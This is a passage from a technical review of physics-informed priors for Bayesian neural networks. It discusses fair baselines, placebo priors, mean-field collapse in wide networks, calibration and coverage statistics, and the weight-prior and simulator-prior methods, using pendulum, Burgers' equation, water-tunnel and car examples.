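| Placebo prior | The physical content mattered, not only the smoothing |

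The extra-input baseline is easy to build. *Physics Guided Recurrent Neural Networks For Modeling Dynamical Systems* (2018) describes a network that receives the physics model's prediction along with the usual measurements and learns from data how far to rely on it. The learned-remainder baseline subtracts the physics prediction from every reading, trains an ordinary BNN on the remainders, and adds the prediction back. This is already a simple functional prior centred on the physics, so a more elaborate prior should have to beat it. The Gaussian process and the ensemble should be fitted to the same remainders. Otherwise they lack the physics, and a comparison with them mixes the effect of the physics with the effect of the method.

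A placebo prior is as smooth and as strong as the physics-informed one but physically wrong. A fair comparison needs one because even a wrong prediction can lower the error if the prior is wide enough. In the earlier example with four readings of one angle, a physics prediction that was off by 0.4 degrees, with a prior scale of 0.4, lowered the squared error from 0.25 to 0.098. A placebo that is off by 1 degree, with a prior scale of 1, still lowers it to 0.20, so about a third of the gain from the physics required no physical knowledge. If the placebo instead has the same scale as the physics, 0.4, the error rises to 0.41. The placebo with its own tuned scale shows how much smoothing alone achieves, while the one with the same scale shows how much the physical content matters when both priors are equally strong.

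For the pendulum, a suitable placebo would be a random curve that reaches the same heights and changes as quickly as the textbook swing but has no regular period. A textbook curve delayed by a few seconds would be a poor choice because it still has the right period.

In a similar test from hydrology, *To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) combined neural networks with several simple models of river flow, including a deliberately implausible one called "NonSense". In that case study, the hybrids could not outperform purely data-driven networks. Their remaining advantage was that they also estimated quantities they had not been trained on. A flexible network can compensate for a poor physical structure, so good predictions do not show that the structure is right. *When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) and *Physics-constrained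 or physics-ignored?* (Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues, 2026) have since used entropy-based measures to check whether the physics in such a hybrid constrains the network.

### Why a weak baseline flatters the physics

Poor training widens the gap between a network with a physics-informed prior and one with a zero-mean prior, even when both have the same data, architecture and inference method. The physics-informed prior starts from a sensible curve, so a badly trained network still predicts something sensible, whereas with a zero-mean prior it predicts a flat line.

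Yang and colleagues' second test used a weak baseline. They predicted how long a steel alloy lasts under load before it fractures, using a batch with 13 measurements. They report $R^2$, the share of variance a model explains, which is zero for a model that always predicts the average. Their physics-informed network scored 0.85 and a plain BNN scored −0.21. Because the BNN did worse than predicting the average, beating it is little evidence that the physics helped. Their method also included pretraining on other data for the alloy and a constraint fitted to related batches, so the physics may account for only part of the gain.

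The best evidence on how common weak baselines are comes from a neighbouring field, the use of machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) found that, of 76 articles claiming to solve these equations faster than standard numerical methods, 60 (79%) broke at least one of two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal runtime, because a standard solver also runs faster on a coarser grid. The second is to compare with an efficient numerical method.

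McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The standard method performed better in seven of them. One network that its developers had reported as 24 times faster turned out to be 10 times slower. Articles with fair baselines also tended to report smaller gains.

These articles used physics as the baseline and machine learning as the new method. A test of a physics-informed prior reverses these roles, with a data-only network as the baseline. In both cases, a weak baseline favours the new method, and researchers have the same incentive to publish a gain. The survey covers speed, not calibration, and excludes problems in which a network learns from measurements, so its 79% figure is not an estimate for BNNs.

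McGreivy and Hakim also found signs of selective reporting. In a random sample of abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 of 232 mentioned only positive ones, and none mentioned only negative ones. In *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, Braun, Raible and Huber (2026) reviewed 212 studies of machine maintenance and found consistent gains from physics over conventional baselines. Selective reporting could produce part of that consistency. Braun and colleagues conclude that several other claimed benefits lack sufficient evidence, and they call for benchmarks that compare different ways of including physics. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) similarly calls for comparisons with strong numerical, statistical and phenomenological alternatives, and for reports of failures as well as successes.

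### How a wide network can ignore its data

A data-only BNN can be a weak baseline even when it is implemented correctly. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that, for a common class of networks, the best mean-field approximation approaches the prior as the layers get wider.

Consider a network with one layer of $M$ hidden units. Its output is the sum of each unit's value $h_j$ times an output weight $w_j$, divided by $\sqrt{M}$ to keep the total at a reasonable size. Mean-field inference treats the weights as independent, so the average prediction is

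$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}[w_j]\,\mathbb{E}[h_j].$$

The theorem concerns odd activation functions, such as tanh, for which reversing the sign of a unit's input reverses the sign of its value. Under a zero-mean prior, both averages in the sum are then zero. To predict anything other than zero on average, the approximation has to move the average weights in both layers away from zero, and the KL term penalises every such move. In the simplest case, a linear network with an input of 1, the penalty for an average prediction of size $m$ is at least $m\sqrt{M}$. The fit can improve only up to a limit that does not depend on $M$, since a network can do no better than match every reading. Beyond some width, the penalty exceeds the improvement in fit, so the optimum leaves the average prediction at zero.

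The exact posterior avoids this problem because it allows $w_j$ and $h_j$ to be correlated. A correlation of $m/\sqrt{M}$ in each unit also gives an average prediction of $m$, with a total KL divergence from the prior of about $m^2/2$. With 10,000 units and $m = 1$, the divergence is about 0.5, compared with at least 100 for independent weights.

Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, derive the width at which this happens in linear networks. For one input scaled to a mean square of 1, the average prediction is exactly zero once

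$$M > \Big(\frac{n\,r}{\sigma^2}\Big)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of readings, $\sigma$ the noise and $r$ the slope of the ordinary least-squares line. With two readings, a slope of 1 and a noise of 0.5, the limit is 64 units. In a very wide network the exact posterior would predict a slope of 0.89 from the same two readings, and the mean-field approximation predicts zero. Twenty readings raise the limit to 6,400 units. The failure is therefore most likely when data are few and noisy, which is also when researchers turn to physics.

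Coker and colleagues' theorem covers networks of any depth, but its bounds are too loose to predict failure at ordinary widths. In experiments, the failure appears at much smaller widths than the bounds imply. In their test with two readings at −1 and 1, networks with more than about 1,000 tanh units predicted values within roughly 0.01 of zero. Sheinkman and Wade saw the same collapse with 500 readings and 1,000 or 2,000 sigmoid units (sigmoid is odd apart from a constant offset). The same networks did not collapse when fitted with HMC. The proof does not extend to ReLU, a popular activation function that sets negative inputs to zero, and Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset on which wide ReLU networks do learn. Even so, the fit got worse with width on every dataset they tried, with either type of activation. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational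 inference* (2022) identifies a further cause: many different weight settings produce the same function, and an independent Gaussian cannot represent them all.

The usual remedy is to shrink the KL term. *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* (Huix, Durmus and colleagues, 2022) showed that in very wide two-layer networks, the data-fit term and the KL term balance only if the KL term is rescaled according to the ratio of readings to units. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that one prominent codebase scales the KL term to between 0.5% and 45% of its true value during training, and that such adjustments are widespread. A researcher who implements the textbook objective without this scaling may get a much worse baseline than an experienced user would.

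Zhang and Randrianarisoa multiplied the KL term by $\tau/M^c$ and found that, as the width grows, no choice of $c$ and $\tau$ recovers both the average prediction and the variance of the exact posterior. With $c = 1/2$ and the right $\tau$, the average prediction matches but the variance stays at its prior value. With $c = 1$, the variance can match, but the average prediction becomes the least-squares fit, unaffected by the prior. A rescaled baseline can therefore be fair in accuracy and unfair in calibration, or the reverse. In a physics-informed network, the physics enters through the same KL term, so shrinking that term also weakens the influence of the physics.

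Two checks can detect a failed baseline. Its error should be clearly lower than a constant prediction's, and its predictions should agree with HMC on a small version of the problem. *Physics-Informed Priors with Application to Boundary Layer Velocity* (Menicali, Richter and Castruccio, 2023), a water-tunnel study, has a mean-field tanh baseline that predicts essentially a flat line. Width may not be the cause, because the network has only ten units per layer.

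### What to score, and on how many cases

Coverage should be reported with interval width, because wide enough intervals can cover anything. When coverage and width both fall, a proper score such as NLL determines whether the result is an improvement. Improper scores can reward overconfidence. For example, Menicali and colleagues used squared bias plus posterior variance, which for any given prediction is lowest when the stated variance is zero. NLL should not be reported alone either because, as Sheinkman and Wade point out, a better log score does not guarantee a smaller prediction error or a more accurate posterior.

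A fair comparison must also report results separately for interpolation, inside the range of the training data, and extrapolation, outside it. When Sheinkman and Wade trained on the middle of their curve and tested on its ends, the coverage of wide networks under HMC fell to almost zero. Overall coverage can look perfect even when coverage in extrapolation is poor. If 80% of test cases are interpolation and 20% are extrapolation, 90% intervals that cover 95% of the former and 70% of the latter have an overall coverage of exactly 90%. Choosing test readings at random from one pendulum swing tests only interpolation, since nearly every test reading has training readings just before and after it. Testing extrapolation requires later times, larger release angles or a different pendulum.

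Coverage is a proportion, so with $n$ independent test cases and a true coverage of 90% its standard error is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/n}$.

| Independent test cases | Standard error (points) | Observed coverage, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.7 | 81% to 99% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 84% to 96% |
| 400 | 1.5 | 87% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 88% to 92% |

If 90% intervals cover 83% of 40 test cases, that result is still compatible with perfect calibration. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the true coverage is 85% instead of 90%, a comparison needs about 315 test cases for interpolation and another 315 for extrapolation.

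Readings from the same swing are not independent, because a network that is wrong at one moment is usually wrong a moment later. If hits and misses within a swing have correlation $r$, then $k$ swings with $m$ readings each are worth only

$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent cases. Forty swings with 100 readings each and $r = 0.5$ amount to 79 cases, not 4,000, and the standard error is 3.4 points instead of 0.5.

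### A protocol that varies data and physics error together

An experiment with one dataset and one physics model can show either a gain or a loss, depending on which dataset and model are chosen. The table gives the expected squared error with a physics prior divided by the expected squared error from the data alone, for one angle with a noise of 1 degree and a prior scale of 0.2. Values above 1 mean that the physics prior increased the error.

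| Readings | Physics exact | Off by 0.2° | Off by 0.4° | Off by 0.8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 1.92 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 1.19 | 4.15 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 3.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.33 |

A physics model that is off by 0.4 degrees halves the error with four readings and increases it by 19% with twenty. Testing several data sizes with one physics model, or several physics models with one data size, would find only part of this pattern. A protocol for BNNs should cover the whole grid:

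1. Choose at least four training sizes and four levels of physics error, including zero. For the damped pendulum, one can keep the true friction fixed and give the prior an equation with all, two-thirds, one-third or none of it. With real measurements, one can start from the best available simulator and remove terms.
2. Before training, set aside separate interpolation and extrapolation tests, each with about 400 independent cases.
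3. In every cell of the grid, train the physics-informed BNN, the data-only BNN, the placebo and the other baselines on the same readings, with equal tuning and a full count of compute.
4. Repeat each cell with at least ten fresh sets of readings and random starts, and report the difference between methods within each repeat.
5. Report RMSE, coverage, width and NLL for both tests, including the cells where the physics did harm.
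6. Run the grid on several systems.

The last step matters because the choice of benchmark can determine which model performs better. Huang and colleagues compared published results for the Fourier neural operator and the U-Net, a standard image-processing network. The Fourier neural operator performed better on every task in one benchmark suite, 43% of the tasks in a second and 20% in a third.

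## What happens when approximate equations set the prior on the weights?

The usual prior on a network's weights contains no physics, because nobody can tell by inspection which weights produce a pendulum's swing. Menicali and colleagues find such weights by fitting a network to an equation, without using any measurements, and then centre the prior on them. They tested the method once with an exact equation and once with an approximate one.

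### From an equation to a prior

For the pendulum, the method would start with a network $f_w(t)$ that takes a time and returns an angle. Training picks $K$ times $t_k$ and minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(f_w''(t_k)+\omega_0^2\sin f_w(t_k)\Big)^2+\big(f_w(0)-\theta_0\big)^2+f_w'(0)^2.$$

The first term is the mean squared violation of the frictionless equation. The other two make the curve start at the release angle $\theta_0$ and at rest. The sum uses no measurements of the moving pendulum. The weights $m_1, m_2, \dots$ that minimise it give a curve that swings forever with the textbook period.

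The second step puts a Gaussian around each of these values. Weight $i$ gets the prior mean $m_i$ and the prior standard deviation

$$\tau_i = \frac{C}{N}\,|m_i|,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the same layer and $C$ is a constant that the modeller chooses. A small $C$ means high trust in the equation.

Only then do the measurements come in. Menicali and colleagues use mean-field variational inference, with 10,000 rounds of optimisation, to update the prior.

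Their network has a second output, the noise variance, which it also learns from the readings. The equation contains no noise, so the first step doesn't determine the weights that feed only this output. The study reports the average of this output as its variance. That average omits how much predictions vary between networks drawn from the posterior, so the full predictive uncertainty is somewhat larger than the figures below.

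### A test with the right equation

The first test uses Burgers' equation, a simple model of a viscous fluid in one dimension:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+u\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}=\nu\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}.$$

Here $u$ is the velocity at position $x$ and time $t$, and $\nu$ is the viscosity. The fluid starts with a sine-shaped velocity profile, which steepens in the middle and then dies away. Menicali and colleagues simulated this flow, picked 50 points at random and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They repeated the experiment with 100 draws of the noise. The network had four hidden layers of ten units, and every weight had a prior standard deviation of 0.0025 instead of one scaled by $C$. For comparison, they trained the same network with a prior that had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

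The median squared bias (the squared error of the average prediction) was 0.0015 with the physics and 0.157 without it, so the typical error was about ten times smaller with the physics.

The table adds two runs with other numbers of readings, each repeated 20 times. The stated variance includes noise, so the fair comparison is with the squared error on a new noisy reading, which is the squared bias plus 0.01.

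| Prior and readings | Squared bias | Stated variance | Error on a new reading | Stated s.d. | Stated ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, 2 | 0.0305 | 0.0003 | 0.20 | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| Physics, 50 | 0.0015 | 0.0108 | 0.107 | 0.104 | 0.97 |
| Physics, 250 | 0.0012 | 0.0116 | 0.106 | 0.108 | 1.02 |
| No physics, 50 | 0.157 | 0.167 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

With 50 readings, both networks' uncertainty estimates are about the right size on average, but the network without physics gets there by fitting nearly all of the fluid's motion as noise. In this test, the physics therefore improved accuracy but barely changed average calibration.

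Placing more trust in the equation made little difference here. Reducing the prior standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowered the squared bias only from 0.0015 to 0.0014, well within the variation between repetitions. When the equation is exact, the prior and the readings agree, so their relative weights in the posterior matter little.

### Two readings and a false sense of precision

With two readings, the typical error in the velocity itself was 0.17, about ten times the reported standard deviation of 0.017. Both figures are medians over repetitions, but even pairing the lower quartile of squared bias (0.0098) with the upper quartile of variance (0.0010) leaves the error about three times the standard deviation. Including the omitted disagreement between networks could narrow the gap, but that disagreement would have to be about 100 times the reported variance to close it.

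This network was still more accurate than the one that had 50 readings and no physics, but its NLL was far worse, roughly 48 against 0.5, if we compute both from the medians and treat the stated variance as constant. So accuracy can improve while calibration worsens, even when the equation is correct.

The size of the error is also odd. In the 50-reading runs, the tightest prior should have kept the network very close to the equation's solution, and its squared bias was 0.0014. If the solution has roughly that squared bias without any data, then two readings made the prediction about twenty times worse. With such a narrow prior, two noisy readings would not normally have that effect under exact Bayesian inference with the correct noise level.

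Menicali and colleagues attribute the small variance to the prior, which they say dominates when readings are few. Another possible cause is that the network estimates the noise from the same two readings that it fits. If the curve passes close to both, the noise estimate is tiny, which then makes the network fit them even more closely. With 50 scattered readings, one curve cannot easily pass through them all, and the noise estimate is close to the true value.

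A second result points to a weakness in the prior. When all 50 readings came from three positions, the squared bias was 0.033, compared with 0.0018 for five positions. None of the three positions lies in the left half of the fluid, and at two of them the true velocity is always zero. The prior is centred on a solution of the equation, but changing its weights independently generally produces a curve that solves no version of the equation. A correction that fits the readings in one place can therefore distort the prediction elsewhere. For the pendulum, one low reading might lower the curve only near that reading instead of reducing the height of every later swing.

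### A test with an approximate turbulence term

The second test used real measurements from a water tunnel. Water flowing along a wall is slowest near the wall and faster further out, in a region called the boundary layer. A camera system had recorded the flow a thousand times a second for five seconds, in a window about 20 centimetres long and 5 centimetres high. Menicali and colleagues averaged the 5,004 snapshots into a smooth velocity profile that rises from 0.4 metres per second near the wall to 0.65 at the top of the window. They gave the network 30 of the 62,372 grid points and had it predict the rest.

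The Navier–Stokes equations, the exact laws of fluid motion, describe the flow at each instant. Averaging them over time introduces an unknown, the Reynolds stress, which is the momentum that turbulent fluctuations carry towards or away from the wall. The averaged equation does not determine this stress, so the study replaces it with a simple, only roughly correct formula based on the local velocity and its gradient. The fitted network violated the resulting equation very little, with a loss of about $10^{-5}$, yet its velocity profile was clearly different from the measured one. A low equation loss therefore does not show that the equation describes the water accurately.

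After seeing this mismatch, Menicali and colleagues lowered their trust in the equation by setting $C = 0.03$. They also tried very high trust ($C = 0.0001$) and a prior without physics. They report one result for each setting, so there is no estimate of how much the scores would vary with other readings.

| | Moderate trust | Very high trust | No physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared bias | 0.00077 | 0.00131 | 0.00420 |
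| Stated variance | 0.0434 | 0.0130 | 0.0777 |
| The study's "MSE" | 0.0442 | 0.0143 | 0.0819 |
| Typical error (m/s) | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.065 |
| Stated s.d. (m/s) | 0.208 | 0.114 | 0.279 |
| Stated ÷ actual | 7.5 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Approximate NLL | −0.64 | −1.20 | −0.33 |
| NLL if the stated s.d. matched the error | −2.17 | −1.90 | −1.32 |

Moderate trust in the approximate equations gave the best predictions. Very high trust raised the squared bias by 70%, although it remained well below that of the network without physics. The one-angle calculation predicts this pattern for an approximate model.

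The study's main score, its "MSE", adds the stated variance to the squared bias and ranks the networks differently. The variance makes up more than 90% of the total in all three cases, so very high trust ranks first, with a score a third as large as that of moderate trust, even though its predictions are worse. In the two-reading Burgers test, raising the stated variance to match the squared bias would have made it better reflect the actual error, but would also have doubled the "MSE".

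Very high trust also ranks first on NLL. All three networks greatly overstate their uncertainty, and the one with very high trust overstates it least. With moderate trust, a 95% interval for a new reading is about 0.8 metres per second wide, more than three times the range of velocities in the window. Such an interval would contain nearly every reading and be of little use to an engineer. When each network's spread is rescaled to match its actual error, as in the last row of the table, moderate trust ranks first.

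The intervals are also too wide at every level of trust in the equation, which is surprising because trusting a wrong equation too much should make them too narrow. The most likely cause is the network's noise output, which still estimates a noise level of 0.1 to 0.3 metres per second even though averaging over thousands of snapshots removes almost all the noise. The same prior might well be overconfident in a better-fitted network, so the water-tunnel result does not settle how an approximate equation affects calibration.

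### How much of the gain comes from a weak baseline?

In both tests, the network without physics predicts a nearly flat line. In the water tunnel, the line is close to the average velocity, so its squared bias of 0.0042 is about what a constant prediction would score. For Burgers' equation, predicting zero velocity everywhere would score about 0.16, calculated from the exact solution. The network without physics scored 0.157, which is hardly better, so it had learned almost nothing from 50 readings.

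In the water tunnel, velocity depends almost entirely on the distance from the wall, so 30 nearly noise-free readings should be enough for a Gaussian process or an ordinary small network to fit the smooth velocity curve well. With moderate trust in the equations, the physics-informed network had a typical error of 0.028 metres per second, or 11% of the range. A competent method without physics might do better.

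With ten units per layer, these networks are far from the very wide ones in Coker and colleagues' proof, and a rough calculation suggests another cause in the Burgers test. Variational inference pays a KL penalty for every weight whose distribution becomes narrower than its prior. Narrowing one weight from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.05 costs

$$-\ln 0.05 + \tfrac12(0.05)^2 - \tfrac12 \approx 2.5$$

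units of log-probability. A perfect fit to 50 readings would reduce the unexplained spread from 0.41 to 0.1, which gains only $50\ln(0.41/0.1)\approx 70$ units. This pays for narrowing about 28 weights, and the network has 382. The objective can therefore favour leaving most weights vague and counting the signal as noise.

The physics-informed network avoids this problem because its prior is already narrow. That prior has a different centre from the baseline's and is 400 times narrower, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of centre and width. A placebo prior with the same width but a centre not based on the physics would separate them.

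A stronger data-only baseline is also available. *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes* (2019) first trains an ordinary network on the data, then centres the weight prior on the trained values, so the Bayesian network starts from a sensible curve without any physics. This baseline could be overconfident because it uses the same readings for both the prior and the posterior, but comparing against it would be a much fairer test of accuracy.

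The very-high-trust run gives a rough estimate of how well the equation predicts on its own. At $C = 0.0001$, the weights between the two hidden layers have a prior standard deviation of about a millionth of their size, so the prediction should be almost exactly the equation's. If so, the equation alone cuts the flat line's squared error by 69%, from 0.0042 to 0.0013, and the 30 measurements cut the remaining error by 41%. The 41% reduction is better evidence for the method because it shows that a network can use a few readings to improve on an approximate equation, while the 69% reduction shows only that the equation is better than a constant.

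The study's other evidence has the same limitation. Menicali and colleagues computed the Reynolds stress from each prediction and found an error about a quarter as large with the physics prior as without it. But their stress formula multiplies by the velocity gradient, which is almost zero for the baseline's flat prediction, so the baseline predicts almost no turbulent stress.

### Why a spread on the weights is hard to read as trust

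An engineer might say that the pendulum equation gets the period right to within 1% but could badly overestimate the height of later swings. Turning that statement into a value of $C$ is difficult. For small changes in the weights, the prior's standard deviation for the angle at time $t$ is approximately

$$\sqrt{\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial f_w(t)}{\partial w_i}\Big)^2\tau_i^2}.$$

The result depends on how sensitive the curve is to each weight at that moment, which is unrelated to where the equation is wrong.

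A minimal example is the curve $f(t) = v\cos(bt)$, which has two weights, $v$ and $b$. Fitting it to a frictionless pendulum with small swings gives $v = 20$ degrees and a value of $b$ that corresponds to a period of six seconds. Suppose each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1% of its fitted value.

| Time | Prior s.d. of the angle | Actual error of the frictionless curve |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 s, passing through the middle | 2.8° | about 1° |
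| 15 s, at a turning point | 0.2° | about 16° |

The prior has almost no uncertainty where the equation is badly wrong and the most where it is nearly right. For the prior to cover the 16-degree error, $v$ would need a standard deviation of about 80%. Because $C$ scales both weights together, $b$ would then have the same 80% standard deviation, and the prior would no longer contain any useful information about the period.

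The formula for $\tau_i$ has two side effects. A weight that happens to be near zero after the first step has almost no freedom to move, even if fitting the data requires it to. Dividing by $N$ also makes the trust placed in the equation depend on the size of the network. Two neighbouring layers of ten units have 110 weights between them, counting the constant added to each unit, and two layers of twenty have 420. At the same $C$, the larger network's prior is nearly four times narrower relative to its weights, even though the modeller's confidence in the equation is the same.

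When all weights share one prior standard deviation $\tau$, the network's depth also affects its uncertainty. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Virtual Flow Metering* (2021), a study of flow rates in oil and gas wells, compares networks with two and five hidden layers of 50 units and finds that the same weight prior gives them different uncertainty away from the data. For the ReLU units it uses, each extra layer multiplies the prior variance of the output by about $25\tau^2$. Three extra layers therefore make the output's standard deviation 3.4 times larger at $\tau = 0.3$ and eight times smaller at $\tau = 0.1$. The study's remedy is to scale the prior to each layer's width so that the output variance stays at one. This controls the overall size of the uncertainty but does not make it larger where a physics model is likely to be wrong.

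Agata and Okazaki (2026), in *Functional-prior-based approaches to Bayesian PDE-constrained inversion using physics-informed neural networks*, show that adjusting the standard deviation of a prior on the weights can be a poor way to control uncertainty. They estimated the speed of seismic waves along a 1.2-kilometre line from travel times within two groups of sensors. No wave crossed the 400 metres between the groups, so the uncertainty there should have been close to the 0.1 kilometres per second that they assumed beforehand. With independent Gaussian priors on the weights, it stayed below 0.05 as they raised the standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.7, and at 0.8 the whole solution diverged. The same kind of prior came close to the correct answer once they passed the network's input through sines and cosines of suitable frequencies. In that test, the prior on wave speed depended as much on the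 network's architecture as on the standard deviation of the weights.

In *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, Alberts and Bilionis (2025) instead use a prior that correlates the weights, so that they vary in combinations that produce plausible functions.

In *Bayesian Neural Networks With Physics-Informed Priors With Application to Boundary Layer Velocity*, the journal version of their study, Menicali, Richter and Castruccio (2025) call confidence in an equation subjective. For independent weights, they recommend choosing the prior variance by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on readings held back from training. They suggest that the variance has a lower limit, below which a few readings can't correct an approximate equation. Cross-validation can find a value of $C$ that predicts well, but the prior then depends on the data, and $C$ becomes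 a tuning constant instead of a statement about the physics.

A weight prior is much easier to interpret when the equation stays outside the network. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Modeling Galactic Gravitational Potentials* (2026) adds a network's output to an explicit formula for a galaxy's gravity. Training begins with a narrow prior on the network's weights, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, and later widens it to 1. Weights near zero produce an output near zero, so the narrow prior keeps the prediction close to the formula, and widening it allows larger corrections.

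## Can a rough simulator serve as a prior over functions?

It is hard to express trust in a physics model as a prior over a network's weights. A simulator's predictions are easier to judge because they come in familiar units such as degrees or metres per second. Two methods use a rough model's predictions to define a prior over functions. SIM-FSVGD, which Rothfuss and colleagues developed for robots, compares networks with simulator runs throughout training. Ghorbanian and colleagues use anchored ensembles, first training the networks to imitate samples from the prior and then fitting them to the data.

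### From simulator runs to a prior

A network in SIM-FSVGD predicts one short step at a time. For the pendulum, the network's input $x$ is the current angle, speed and motor command, and its output is the angle and speed a moment later. The physics model $g(x,\phi)$ predicts the same quantities from the same input, given a set of parameters $\phi$. It can be any program that returns an output for an input, because the method does not require the model's equations.

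The method builds the prior in four steps:

1. Pick inputs at random from the range of interest and add those of the training data, giving $x_1,\dots,x_k$.
2. Draw parameter values, such as a mass and a length, from their plausible ranges, and run the simulator at every input.
3. Draw a random curve $\delta$ from a Gaussian process with mean zero and add it to the simulator's outputs. This gap process stands for whatever the simulator leaves out:
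$$h = \big(g(x_1,\phi)+\delta(x_1),\ \dots,\ g(x_k,\phi)+\delta(x_k)\big).$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the results. The Gaussian with that mean and covariance is the prior.

A fifth step moves a set of $L$ networks towards the posterior, using a form of Stein variational gradient descent that acts on predictions. If $h_l$ contains the predictions of network $l$ at the chosen inputs, its posterior probability rises fastest in the direction

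$$s_l = \nabla \log p(\mathcal{D}\mid h_l) - \Sigma^{-1}(h_l-\mu).$$

The first term pulls the predictions towards the readings, and the second pulls them towards the average simulator run. The method then changes the predictions of network $l$ in the direction

$$u_l = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big[k(h_i,h_l)\,s_i + \nabla_{h_i}k(h_i,h_l)\Big],$$

where $k$ is large when two networks make similar predictions. Similar networks share their pulls, while the last term pushes them apart. The chain rule converts the change in predictions into a change in weights. The method repeats all of this with fresh random inputs as training goes on.

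Suppose that at one input the simulator runs have a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees per second and the gap process has a standard deviation of 0.4. The prior then has a standard deviation of 0.5. A reading with an error of 0.1 gets 25 times as much weight as the prior, so the simulator matters mainly between and beyond the readings.

The Gaussian in step 4 loses some information. If half the simulated pendulums swing left and half swing right, the Gaussian centres on a pendulum that hangs still, which no run produced. In *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) tested a prior made of two separate families of curves. The Gaussian found only one family, while a slower way of estimating the prior found both. They kept the Gaussian for all their main experiments because it worked well enough there.

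### What the gap process assumes

The gap process is a discrepancy term of the kind statisticians have long added to physics models. Its two parameters are its standard deviation, which is the prior scale $t$, and its length scale, which is the earlier correlation length $\ell$ applied to all the network's inputs instead of to time alone. The length scale determines whether the simulator's error is modeled as systematic (large $\ell$) or local (small $\ell$).

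The error of the frictionless pendulum is much simpler when predicting one step at a time. Over time, the error changes sign every half swing, but it is simply proportional to the current velocity, because friction always slows the pendulum. With the damping of 0.2 used earlier, ignoring friction for a tenth of a second makes the predicted velocity too high by 0.4 degrees per second when the pendulum moves at 20 degrees per second, and by 0.2 when it moves at 10. On the return swing, at −20, the error is the same size as at 20 but has the opposite sign. The table shows how strongly these errors are correlated at three length scales, using the correlation function from the one-angle example.

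| Length scale (°/s) | Correlation between errors at 20 and 10 °/s | Correlation between errors at 20 and −20 °/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.92 |

With a length scale of 5, a reading barely corrects predictions at other speeds, and with 100, it shifts the prediction for the return swing in the wrong direction. A length scale of 20 avoids both problems, so readings from the first swing improve the prediction of every later swing. The gap process still has the same standard deviation at every input, although the true error is zero at the turning points.

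Leaving out the gap process can turn the simulator into a hard constraint. Rothfuss and colleagues' pendulum equation has four uncertain parameters, but they affect the acceleration only through two ratios: the pull of gravity and the pull of the motor, each relative to the moment of inertia. Over a short step, the simulator runs can therefore differ in essentially two ways, neither of which represents friction, however many inputs the method samples. A prior built from these runs alone gives friction practically no probability, and in principle no amount of data could correct that.

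Adding the gap process helped for the pendulum in two studies, but the evidence for other systems is less clear. Rothfuss and colleagues found that it improved NLL, particularly for the pendulum and a simulated race car. Treven and colleagues, who include the same researchers, later found a benefit only for the pendulum, and only with a lot of training data. On the simulated race car and two other systems, a prior without the gap process did just as well. They suggest that the parameter draws in those systems were varied enough to make up for what the simulator lacked.

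### Tests on a pendulum and two cars

Rothfuss and colleagues tested SIM-FSVGD on a simulated pendulum, a simulated race car and a real radio-controlled car. For both cars, the prior came from a kinematic bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one and calculates the car's path without tyre forces, so the modelled car cannot skid. The simulated race car included tyre forces, and the real car's motor was strong enough to make it drift in ways that even the more detailed simulation did not capture. The real car's commands took about 80 milliseconds to have an effect, more than two time steps, so the network also received the last three commands.

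The first of three baselines, a data-only network, used the same inference method with a generic smooth prior over functions. The second, a fitted simulator, adjusted the physics model's parameters to the data but could not add missing forces. The third, a grey-box model, fitted the simulator first and then trained a Bayesian network on the remaining error.

When training data were scarce, SIM-FSVGD had the lowest NLL on all three systems, by orders of magnitude according to Rothfuss and colleagues. Its lead shrank as data accumulated, until it performed about as well as other baselines. Treven and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of gene expression in single cells and of the climate in a greenhouse. On the real car they also measured RMSE, and SIM-FSVGD again did best. With plenty of data, only the version without the gap process matched it.

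A very large gap in NLL suggests that the baselines are overconfident. If a baseline's errors were 100 times larger but its stated uncertainty grew to match, its NLL would rise by only $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ for each predicted quantity. But an error of 20 stated standard deviations adds 200. The physics may therefore have helped mostly by preventing confident mistakes. Neither study reports coverage, so it is unclear whether SIM-FSVGD's 90% intervals contain about 90% of the true values.

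The choice of data also limits what these scores show. Rothfuss and colleagues trained on independently sampled transitions. If the test transitions came from the same range of speeds and steering angles, the scores measure interpolation, where a physics prior matters least.

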